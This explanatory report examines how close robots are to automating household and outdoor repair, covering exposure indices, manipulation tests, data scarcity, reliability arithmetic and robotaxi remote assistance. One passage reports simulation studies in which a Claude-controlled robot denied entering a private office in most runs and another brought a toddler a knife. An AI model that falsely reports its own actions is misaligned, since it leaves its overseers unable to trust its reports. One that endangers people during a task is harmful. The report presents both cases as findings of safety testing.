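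For repair the more serious problem is the addition. To see which capabilities matter most, the researchers removed them one at a time and recalculated the ranking. Taking out touch and force sensing made the least difference of all 16. The average occupation moved by 0.4 percentile points. Yet a plumber without any sense of force can't tell a turning thread from a twisting pipe, and the whole job fails. In a sum, 15 strengths make up for one missing skill, whereas a repair is more like a chain that breaks at its weakest link. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their index can't represent a task that needs several capabilities at once. (Removing all the manipulation capabilities together does change the ranking substantially.)

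### Why repair scores low in one study and high in the other

The two results are compatible because Legate-Yang and Massenkoff asked what robots can already do, while Sartor and colleagues asked which jobs use abilities that roboticists are trying to build. Tree trimmers get a high score in the second study because they need to judge distances, keep their hands steady and know where the next branch is, which are all subjects of robotics research. They get that score whether or not any robot can climb and trim a tree.

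The studies also cover different groups, since "general repair" is narrower than the installation and repair family. That family includes people who fit new equipment, and fitting a new part is usually easier than removing an old one. But this difference can't account for much of the gap. The larger cause is that one study considered only what today's robots can do, while the other assumed the robots would work.

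Relatedness to robotics, demonstrated ability and cost are separate measures, and a task can do well on one and badly on another. Packing cartons does well on all three. Welding does well on the first two, but the robots for the whole job cost five times too much. Loosening a rusted joint behind a hallway wall is closely related to robotics because it involves gripping, tool use and force sensing, but no robot has yet been shown to do it, so there is no machine to price.

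Gaps like these are common outside robotics too. Sartor and colleagues cite work on computer vision by Svanberg and others, which found that only a minority of the tasks exposed to AI would have been cost-effective to automate at the prices of the time.

Anthropic's index is much more useful for maintenance than the scores from Sartor and colleagues, which mostly separate physical work from desk work. Nearly every repair is physical, so those scores, like Moravec's paradox, are little help in predicting whether roof or drain repair will be automated first. Anthropic's four levels do help with that, because a forecaster can ask which row of the table any repair is in now and what would move it down a row.

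### Exposure scores and actual jobs

People misread exposure scores as forecasts of job losses long before such scores existed for modern robots. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of US employment was at risk from new technologies, a figure that OODA Loop's *No, AI Robots Won’t Take All Our Jobs* describes as one of many warnings about the end of employment. Machine-learning researchers had helped them label 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to 702. They were estimating what computers might become able to do over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. The estimate came before robot foundation models and ignored the cost of the machines, so it is now only of historical interest.

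Exposure to foreign competition has a similar history. In a separate paper on AI and the labour market, Anthropic describes an earlier attempt to identify American jobs that companies could move abroad. Employment in most of those jobs kept growing.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment declined more in jobs more exposed to robots. Research on robots that firms actually installed is less consistent. Acemoglu (2025) cites several studies that found harm to production workers or to workers with less education. He also cites a French study that found employment gains even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish study that found no harm to low-skilled workers from advanced equipment. The French and Finnish studies counted other machinery along with robots, which may explain part of the difference.

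Employment is a poor guide to whether machines have taken over a task. A firm that automates greasing and inspection may get more orders and hire more mechanics for the remaining repairs, even as machines do a growing share of the maintenance.

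## How well robots handle parts, tools and pipes

Tests of robots at work are more direct evidence than exposure scores. Robots don't yet mend leaks in unfamiliar houses, so the closest evidence comes from tests of smaller tasks that are also part of a repair, such as pushing in a plug, turning a key or driving a screw.

### Five levels of readiness

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated 14 tasks for Epoch AI in February. They counted only robots that worked without human control, and gave each task one of five levels based on reliability, speed, cost and transfer.

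| Level | What robots can do | Example from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | only fragments of the task | assembling flat-pack furniture |
| Significant limits in lab | separate skills, under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects |
| Validated in lab | most of the task, fairly reliably, in a controlled place | sorting packages on a conveyor belt |
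| Pilot deployment | real work in a small area or a narrow role | delivering food |
| Production deployment | commercial work that pays | picking items in a warehouse |

The cable task was to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer case and have the computer start. No robot had tried it, though some had done easier versions. In one experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, taking 27 seconds for each. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claimed 99% reliability at human speed for humanoid robots that plug flexible cables into battery packs, which is harder because the cables twist and sag. But all these robots worked on ports that were easy to reach. The inside of a computer case, like the cupboard under a sink, is cramped and partly out of the camera's view.

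The closest attempt at assembling furniture was a Berkeley robot that held planks in position while a person drove every screw. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

Robots have inserted small objects, including earphones, shoelaces and keys. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, taking about five times as long as a person would. Rivière and Denain noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the company had trained it on those locks.

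Using the key was one of Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympic" challenges. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, but its average success rate on the tasks was about 52%. One filmed success is enough to complete a challenge, so a company can complete most of them with a robot that fails about half the time. A repair requires dozens of such movements, and the chance of a failure grows with each one.

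Rivière and Denain call transfer, a robot's ability to apply what it has learned to new tasks and settings, the main bottleneck. Most companies had trained a robot for one task in one setting and filmed it there. "Unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed," they write. The best exceptions were folding laundry and tidying bedrooms, which Physical Intelligence's robots could also do in homes that were not in their training data. Factory robots can often manage without transfer, but plumbing requires it because the setting changes from job to job.

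Speed mattered less in their view. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. (A family whose water is off might see it differently.)

### General-purpose models at the controls

Later results have made part of this review out of date. In February, the best robots ran on models that companies had trained on robot data. *JustRUA* (2026) describes a newer approach in which OpenAI's GPT-6, a general-purpose model with no robot training, controls the robot.

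*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had several such models steer a simulated arm in kitchen tasks like putting a plate on a stove. The models saw camera pictures and readings from the gripper's force sensors. They did poorly at first, finishing between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks in results published in July.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its launch videos included three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house and a car's transmission, which led people to wonder whether it could also control a robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). An OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was very good.

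*VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes how this kind of control works. Astra receives an instruction, live pictures from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and the measured position of the arms. It plans a movement lasting one to three seconds, the robot carries it out, and Astra receives new pictures before planning the next one. Astra specifies only where the hand should go, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles.

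In that trial Astra picked out the right objects every time, on a robot it had never been trained to use, and made sensible progress even without a demonstration. It was weaker at physical execution, where models trained for robots kept their advantage. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. With so few attempts, the true rate for the puzzle piece could be from about 1% to 32%, but that is still far below the rate for the block. Pushing a pipe into a fitting is much more like placing the puzzle piece.

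In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, a real two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, in 41.2%, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Over 480 attempts, chance could shift a figure like that by about 4 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the improvement. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Both are useful signs for handling hoses and cables, because limp objects have long been among the hardest for robots. XDOF expects the test to become too easy for models soon.

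Bhamidipaty and colleagues' statement that Astra beat specialised robot models seems to conflict with the result in *VICTR*, probably because the tests reward different skills. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), one of the two evaluations behind the statement, found Astra strong at understanding a task but limited in precise control. A model can outscore others on average because it understands what to do, yet do worse than them on tasks where success depends on the last two millimetres of movement.

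A model's reaction speed also matters. Berman and colleagues estimated that a walking robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested could give one every few seconds. They paused the simulation while the models computed their commands. An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop and wait, but when a seized thread suddenly gives, the wrench jumps within a fraction of a second, and the robot has to catch it before it hits the wall.

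Engineers can get around this by combining two models. In Figure's humanoids, a slow model interprets the scene and guides a fast one that adjusts the movements 200 times a second. But when Berman and colleagues had general-purpose models supervise a trained robot model, the pair did worse on familiar tasks than the robot model alone, because the supervisors overrode its good suggestions. The strongest supervisors did have some successes on three new tasks that the robot model always failed.

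Scores like these deserve some caution. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that robot tests are expensive, partly because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, and that people start to cheat once a test becomes popular. In one public comparison that relies on volunteers, some teams signed up to judge pairs of robot models but often didn't finish. Companies also have an interest in the outcome. Toropov (2026), writing for Toloka, which sells training data, reports in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* that Astra chose and handled the right object in 90% of attempts, at about $5 an attempt, compared with 30% for conventional robot software.

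### Screws, seized threads and the sense of touch

Before a maintenance robot can take out a screw, it has to work out what is holding the part. The planning program in *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system* (Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues, 2025) has terms for two parts that share an axis, two parts whose surfaces lie against each other, and one part screwed into another, but none for parts that have rusted together.

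The manuscript dates from 2017, and a modern model would recognise rust at once. But the tests described so far help very little with deciding what to do about it, since none of them includes a seized part.

Part of the difficulty is strength. A plumber who pulls on a 40-centimetre wrench with 400 newtons, roughly the weight of 40 kilograms, applies 160 newton-metres of torque. A light robot arm that can push with 50 newtons gets 20 newton-metres from the same wrench. A stronger arm is heavier and more dangerous in a hallway. A powered wrench would supply the torque, but its hammering can crack an old pipe, so the robot would still need to sense how the metal was responding.

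Many robots work without a sense of touch. Holson had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, but he learned that Physical Intelligence's robots used only cameras when he visited the company. A camera on the wrist records the rubber fingers bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the model learns to estimate the force from those images. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are still expensive, delicate and far behind cameras.

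Estimating force from camera images depends on something visibly bending. It should work for a rubber hose or a plastic clip, and perhaps for a wrench that the robot holds in rubber fingers. It will be much less useful when the robot has an arm inside a wall and dust on the lens, or when the first sign of trouble is a creak. A robot can also estimate force from how hard its motors are working, but friction in the joints makes that estimate less accurate.

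### How a robot foundation model learns a movement

Engineers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the internet, which can recognise a wrench and roughly describe what people do with one. They then train it on robot recordings, most of which come from teleoperation, where a person controls the robot remotely. The operator repeats a task, often hundreds of times, while a computer stores the camera images, the joint positions and the movements the operator commanded.

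The model learns to copy the operator. Let *o* be what the robot senses at one moment, *l* the instruction and *a* the movement the operator made. Engineers adjust the model *π* until its own movement, *π*(*o*, *l*), is as close as possible to *a*. In the simplest version they minimise the average of

(*a* − *π*(*o*, *l*))²

over all the recorded moments. A model of this type is called a vision-language-action model. Other companies train a model to predict the next seconds of video and then derive the movements from the prediction, or begin with enormous numbers of simulated robots.

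Finally, the engineers fine-tune the model on recordings of the particular task. Physical Intelligence reported using less than nine hours of recordings for most of its Olympic tasks. Messier tasks need more data. Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 demonstrations of an easy version of lacing a shoe, and its robot succeeded 70% of the time. For a messier version, it recorded 3,000 demonstrations, but the robot succeeded only 40% of the time.

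Broad training seems to help. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, in which a fine-tuned general model matched or beat single-task models on nearly everything.

The formula also shows why missing force data can be so harmful. When the plumber pulls on the wrench and the thread turns, the plumber keeps going, say at 10 centimetres a second. If the whole pipe twists instead, the plumber stops. The two cases look alike on camera, so *o* is the same in both if nobody has recorded the force. If both happen equally often, the movement with the smallest average error is 5 centimetres a second, which is wrong every time. Newer methods let the model learn a range of possible movements instead of an average, but the robot would still pick the right one only about half the time. More recordings without force data wouldn't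 improve on that.

### Why repair data are scarce, and who is collecting them

Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable collection of data exists on the forces people use in repair work. The internet has plenty of repair videos. However, they don't record the torque on the wrench, and the person filming usually cuts out the long struggle with a fitting.

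Repairs also vary more than most of the work that companies record. A warehouse robot may pick up similar boxes thousands of times in a week, but seized valves differ in their limescale, bad paint and earlier plumbing work. Each valve also provides only one recording, because it is no longer seized once somebody frees it.

Some companies now pay for such recordings. In October 2026, HUMXN (2026), a firm that sells training data, announced that it would pay local companies to do selected home repairs in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, at no charge to the householder. The offer includes plumbing, electrical work, heating and air conditioning, and duct and carpet cleaning. The technician makes a normal visit while wearing recording equipment, and robotics firms can buy the resulting data. HUMXN chose cities with different climates and buildings so that the recordings would cover different equipment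 and faults.

This method captures what a staged demonstration would miss, such as what the technician checks first and what they do when the original plan fails. HUMXN gave no target for the number of visits or hours, so the project's scale is hard to judge. HUMXN also didn't mention measuring force, and Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* describes the recordings as video. The recordings should therefore be more useful for teaching a robot where to look for a leak than how hard to pull.

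### Whether more data will be enough

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, thinks the robot industry is collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips struggles to pick up and light a match despite being able to see it. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to capture and encode them. Nobody has done the same for touch, so he expects robots that learn from videos of people to remain clumsy.

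Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, is more concerned about the quantity of robot data. In *Science Robotics* in 2025, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and he called the difference between that and the available robot data a "100,000-year data gap". Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time, which is about the size of a large collection of training text.

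A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, about as many as the roughly half a million plumbers and pipefitters in the United States work in a year. Paying them all an extra $5 an hour to wear cameras for that year would cost about $4.4 billion. The comparison is rough, because an hour of video isn't equivalent to an hour of reading, but it suggests that the gap is more a problem of money and organisation than a fundamental limit. Goldberg thinks engineers can close it if companies use conventional engineering to build robots that are useful now, then collect data while the robots work. For repair, this plan has the same difficulty as Bengio's loop, because the robots that are useful now don't free seized fittings.

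Physical Intelligence's robot completed Holson's key task using cameras and a few hours of recordings, although Holson had thought the task would need force sensing. People who expect scaling to work can cite this as good evidence that not all fine handling depends on touch. It is weaker evidence about repair, because the locks were familiar and the key turned easily.

Holson also told Scientific American that each step towards handling new situations seems to take about ten times as much data. Suppose a robot can learn one kind of joint in one place from nine hours of recordings, and needs four more steps to cope with other materials, ages, positions and faults. It would then need 90,000 hours of recordings, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people. A large company could afford that for a common repair, but it probably wouldn't pay as much for each of several hundred rare ones unless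 what the robot learned from one carried over to the next.

Supporters of general-purpose models have the strongest new evidence. Astra could interpret unfamiliar scenes and robots without any robot training, which suggests that much of the knowledge Goldberg wanted to collect with robots can come from other sources. The failures cluster at the moment of contact, as Brooks would predict. The results so far fit a mixed view, in which general models are quickly closing the gap in understanding but the gap in touch remains.

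Simulation could let robots practice without wear or danger, and 虎嗅网 reports that one researcher used Astra to turn recordings from a real robot into a simulated scene with working physics. Simulation is less promising for corrosion, because it requires a value for how strongly the rust grips, and nobody has measured that.

A better solution might be to let robots practise on old pipework, which demolition firms throw away by the tonne. A company could clamp the pipes to benches and fit the robots with force sensors. A hundred robots working 20 hours a day would collect 730,000 hours of data in a year, including failed attempts, which householders would be reluctant to allow in their homes. *VICTR* suggests that a model like Astra may learn more from its own attempts, with feedback on which ones worked, than from human demonstrations. Touch could stop being the main obstacle within a few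 years if a company does this at scale, but it could remain so for decades if companies keep to warehouses and kitchens.

### What simulated robots can show about real houses

A robot that can loosen a joint also has to understand the room around it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. In one, a simulated robot brought a toddler a knife. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had gone in. A false report from a repair robot working alone could be worse than clumsy handling, because nobody else would be there to check a joint it reported as dry.

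Like the knife figure, this isn't a normal error rate, but such tests reveal kinds of mistakes that are better found in simulation than in a real home. Simulation also lets researchers repeat a situation a hundred times and change one thing at a time. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of transfer that would be very expensive with real machines. A model practises each of ten household and industrial tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details.

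Some mistakes that models make in simulation also occur in real buildings. Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a four-legged robot up to a table marked with a blue cross, and many stopped too far away, both in simulation and in a real office. In the office, models also made mistakes that the researchers hadn't simulated. One steered the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. Another wrongly judged that a bin was safely out of the way, and the robot walked into it and dragged it for a couple of metres. These models predate Astra, which might well do better, but houses also have plenty of mirrors and clutter.

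Success at handling objects in simulation is weaker evidence. Rivière and Denain note that simulation results carry over to the real world more reliably for navigation, where a robot can be ten centimetres off and still cross the room. A robot that frees a thousand simulated threads has learned to deal with rust only as a programmer modelled it. A much better test for a repair forecast would be to give the robot a few hundred seized joints from demolished houses, none of them in its training data, and count how many it loosens and how many pipes it cracks.

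## How reliable a robot must be to work without a person on site

A robot that loosened 99 out of 100 rusted joints would be about as good at that step as a plumber. But loosening the joint is only one step in the repair, and a robot working alone has to complete every step.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that repairing the hallway leak takes 30 steps, such as closing the valve, cutting the plaster and fitting the new part. If a robot completes each step independently with probability *p*, it completes a job of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that is 99% reliable at each step would complete the repair with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so it would fail about one such job in four despite being nearly perfect at each step.

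| Success at each step | Finishes a 10-step job | Finishes a 30-step job | Finishes a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

To finish 95% of 30-step jobs, the robot must succeed at each step about 99.83% of the time (the 30th root of 0.95). It can make only one error in roughly 600 steps, instead of one in 100.

A robot can also become reliable enough by catching and repairing its own mistakes. If it repairs half of its errors, a step it gets right 99% of the time in effect succeeds 99.5% of the time, and it finishes 86% of the jobs. To finish 95%, it would have to repair 83% of its errors. That may be easier than making its hands six times as accurate, at least for errors it can undo. It can unscrew a cross-threaded fitting and try again, but repairing a cracked pipe requires cutting more plaster. Anthropic found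 that newer general-purpose models are better at recognising when a robot's proposed movement will fail, although their supervision still makes robots perform somewhat worse on familiar tasks.

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but in real houses they cluster. Suppose nine houses in ten are easy, with 99.9% success at each step, and the tenth is so dark and corroded that the success rate is only 90.9%. The average success rate per step is still 99%, but the robot finishes 88% of its jobs instead of 74%, because most of the errors occur in the same few houses.

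Checking also helps less when errors cluster in the same houses. If dust on the lens makes the robot misplace a fitting, it will probably also hide the drip. If the robot catches half of its errors in the easy houses and none in the bad ones, checking raises its success rate only from 88% to 89%. A firm would do much better by identifying the bad houses beforehand, perhaps from the owner's photographs, and sending a plumber to those. In the rest, the robot would finish 97% of the jobs even without checking.

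### Breakdowns, interventions and the distance to help

Engineers measure how often a machine breaks down by its mean time between failures, which is the total hours worked divided by the number of failures. Makers of factory robots claim between 40,000 and 100,000 hours, according to *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019). A figure of 100,000 hours means that in a plant with 1,000 robots, one breaks down about every 100 hours, not that a single robot will run for 11 years.

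If failures arrive at a steady average rate, a robot with a mean time between failures of *M* hours has a probability of *e*^(−*t*/*M*) of finishing a *t*-hour job without failing. *M* depends heavily on where the robot works, so a figure from a smooth factory floor is nearly useless for a muddy slope. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* calls mobile robots "notoriously unreliable" and extends mean time between failures so that the failure rate changes with operating conditions.

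A robot that is working properly can still need help, for example when a pram blocks the stairs or the robot can't find the valve. Interventions per hour, the number of times a person has to step in divided by the hours the robot works, includes these cases as well as breakdowns. Whether a robot can work unattended depends more on this rate, and on how far away the person is, than on how often the robot breaks down.

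Suppose that a robot needs someone to come to it once in 20 hours. In a warehouse, a worker walks over and spends five minutes setting it right, so one person could look after 240 robots. On a remote hillside the same rescue might take four hours, most of it driving and walking, and one person could look after only five. If the robot is also three times as slow as a person, its 20 hours replace less than seven hours of human work, and the rescue uses up four of them. (What a failed visit costs in money is a further question.)

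This is why warehouse robots can be worth their cost even with failure rates that would be too high elsewhere. The roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed estimated that warehouse handling is more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. When Amazon's Vulcan arm can't handle an item, it calls for help from a person who is already in the building.

### What field trials have measured

Early robots used outside factories broke down often. *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) found that ground robots for military and search-and-rescue work ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures, depending on what counts as a failure. By the formula above, such a robot would finish a four-hour repair without breaking down 51% to 82% of the time. The control system and the parts that move or grip were the most common sources of physical failure. In two of the studies the paper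 drew on, people could repair two thirds of the failures in the field, but in another, 94% of failures stopped the task until someone repaired the robot. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) covered 15 models, using evidence from the World Trade Center rescue and two years of regular use of 13 robots.

Those machines are now outdated. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent record of interventions. In 2023 and 2024, the team sent ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms, to map trees in Finland, Switzerland and Britain. The hardware held up well against branches, mud and undergrowth, and the robot walked on its own for more than 90% of the mission time.

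Despite that percentage, the mission table shows that a safety operator stepped in 67 times over 16 missions, during which the robot walked 4.1 kilometres in 2.8 hours. That is about one intervention every two and a half minutes. Both figures can be true because most interventions took less than 20 seconds. Only three missions needed no help. The rate is rough, because the operators varied in how readily they took over and the software changed between trips, but it is still hundreds of times too high for a robot that works alone an hour's drive from the nearest technician.

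A legged robot that measured volcanic gas on Mount Etna did better. *Large-Scale Autonomous Gas Monitoring for Volcanic Environments* (2026) reports three missions with four, zero and three interventions, most of them short and meant to protect the equipment. Teams of robots have additional problems. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a rehearsal for moon missions in which water damage disabled one robot within two days, and a software and network fault kept another idle for 31.8% of the final mission. Across the team, robots spent 52% of the time not working on any target, though some of that was waiting rather than breakdown.

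Inspection on prepared routes looks much closer to routine service. In *Harness Robotic OS* (2026), a four-legged patrol robot reached every waypoint in its trials and could run for more than three hours. It detected 95% of overflowing bins but only 85% of damaged public facilities, the category that matters most for maintenance, probably because damage varies so much. The paper also reports an overall missed-detection rate below 5%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless they measure different things. The trials were too short to give a useful mean time between failures.

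Public evidence on the reliability of delivery robots is mostly testimony from people in the industry. Rivière and Denain say that wheeled robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road, while drones have less trouble because they fly over obstacles.

### Robotaxis and the people behind them

Robotaxis are the largest test so far of machines working in public with nobody aboard to take over. Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) states that around 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to an assistant and can accept or reject the answer, but the assistant doesn't steer the car.

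Those numbers limit how much remote help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars give more than 400,000 rides in that time, so help averages at most about 1.8 minutes a ride. If the cars average 15 miles an hour over their four million weekly miles, that is at most 2.6 minutes of help per hour of driving. The true figure must be lower because the assistants are sometimes idle, so by this measure the cars already drive mostly without help.

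Robotaxi companies don't publish how often their cars need remote help. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer. The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, doesn't require driverless services with a deployment permit to report disengagements (moments when the automated system gives up control). State filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut provide a rough substitute. For the second quarter of 2026, the filings of the robotaxi company Zoox contain records of 935 driverless stoppages and 50,433 driverless trips, or about one stoppage for every 54 trips. California defines a stoppage as a halt of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Some stoppages may have happened between trips, so this isn't quite a failure rate per ride.

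Remote help can go wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Some problems also require a person at the car. Waymo has a roadside team, but *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* quotes a call in which a remote worker told an emergency dispatcher that a car couldn't turn around where the highway patrol had sent everyone back. The worker wanted officers to drive it away.

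A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how linked failures can strain remote assistance. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo (2026), in a filing to the state regulator, this worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests arrived much faster than usual, answers slowed, and some cars were left waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service an hour later. Between noon and 11 pm, its 829 cars in the area logged 1,593 stoppages. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile networks.

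Waymo has since added a way to mark a blacked-out district so that cars there send fewer queries, which should help in the next blackout. But on 4 July 2026, fireworks traffic trapped dozens of its cars together, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.

Remote support is harder to staff for maintenance robots than for robotaxis, because much of the demand for maintenance comes in bursts. A hard frost can split thousands of pipes in one night, and a storm can bring down branches, power lines and phone masts together. A repair firm with only enough remote staff for an average day would run short during these bursts.

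### What goes wrong outdoors

Better cameras don't solve the old problem of soft ground. Mattamala and colleagues' robot ran into bog-holes and dense undergrowth that the researchers judged neither cameras nor laser scanners could have detected in advance. Its sensors were about 60 centimetres above the ground, so tall plants hid the terrain ahead, and in June metre-high growth kept it out of one part of a wood. The researchers concluded that the robot would benefit from longer legs and different feet.

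Rain damages electronics and changes the ground. A small military robot described in *ground drones falling apart* (2003) had an 80% failure rate. Cold and rain stopped it, and vibration severely damaged it. Modern machines have much better seals, but water can still stop them. Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of heavy rain on 18 November 2026, but some cars still stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company then paused its Bay Area service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

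Low sun can wash out a camera image, and dust scatters the light of a laser scanner. A plumber can squint or wipe their glasses, but a robot needs somewhere to wait until conditions improve, or a spare sensor or wiper, which adds weight and can itself fail.

Cold reduces the energy a battery can deliver, but it no longer has to stop a robot. Rivière and Denain mention a Unitree humanoid that walked in snow at −47°C for several hours. Short running time is the harder problem. The 2003 robot needed new batteries every hour and a half, and ANYmal also runs for about 90 minutes, though it does far more with the energy. Some newer legged robots last longer. Wheeled robots can run for 10 to 20 hours, but they struggle on slopes and rough ground, where much outdoor maintenance is done. Running a saw would shorten all of these times.

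A robot that loses its signal can no longer get remote help. In the forests, the robot's own Wi-Fi was too weak for the operator to follow a mission, so the team set up a few relays, generally four. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a repair robot that needs somebody to set up relays first still needs a person on site. Losing contact is less serious for a truck. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that if no remote specialist responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

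Finally, the robot itself gets damaged. Skild AI, which makes robot control software, has shown a model that adapts to jammed motors and missing limbs without retraining. Somebody still has to repair the robot, but if it can get back to the road on its own, they can repair it in a workshop without a four-hour rescue first.

### Whether more data will remove rare failures

For people who expect data to make robots reliable, driving is stronger evidence than the robot that learned to turn a key from camera images alone, because driving safety depends on rare events. Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Even if that figure is somewhat generous, the improvement is large, and the system achieved it after encountering a huge number of odd situations.

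Roadworks are a counterexample. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) recounts that Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones in June, and resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another active closure, and six days later California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles by the end of the month. The company knew about the failure and had good reason to fix it, as well as plenty of data. But each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and lorries, so roadworks are really thousands of different rare situations. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes the same thing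 happening as the cars reach new cities.

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the share of future cases that will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If a firm has logged 10,000 repair visits and 300 situations occurred only once each, about 3% of the next visits will bring a situation that isn't in the log. That share falls as the firm logs more visits, but often slowly, because new situations keep turning up for the first time while earlier ones recur.

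A robot with good general understanding may cope with a situation it hasn't seen before. But more recordings can't help when its sensors can't detect what matters. If grass hides a bog-hole, for example, another thousand hours of forest video will still show only grass. More recordings therefore seem likely to fix rare failures that resemble one another and that the robot's sensors can detect, but not other rare failures, many of which occur in old buildings.

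### How far driving is a guide to repair

Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The rides differ, but all involve the same few activities on roads with common rules. Repair has far less volume, and the work varies much more from hour to hour.

Reliability would also take longer to prove for repair robots than for robotaxis. If a robot does *n* jobs without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one job in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a company therefore needs 30,000 jobs in a row without a serious failure. Waymo gives that many rides in California in less than a day. A hundred repair robots making two visits a day would take 150 days. If those visits were spread evenly over 300 kinds of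 repair, each kind would have only 100 successful results, enough to show that its failure rate is below about 3%. Some failures might not have been discovered by then, because a slow leak can take months to stain the ceiling, whereas a crash is obvious at once.

A self-driving car can also handle most confusing situations reasonably well by stopping. This blocks traffic, as it has in San Francisco, but seldom makes the original problem worse. A robot that stops halfway through a repair may leave a gas pipe open or a family without water.

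One reply is that driving is in some ways harder to automate than repair. A car at speed has to react in a fraction of a second, and its mistakes can kill people. A robot under a sink can pause for a minute while someone in an office looks at its camera image, and it can try the fitting again. A repair firm could therefore start with much more human help than Waymo uses, say one remote worker for every four robots, and reduce it as the robots improve. General-purpose models also start with knowledge that driving companies had to build up over many miles of driving, and a fix that works on one robot can be sent to the whole fleet overnight.

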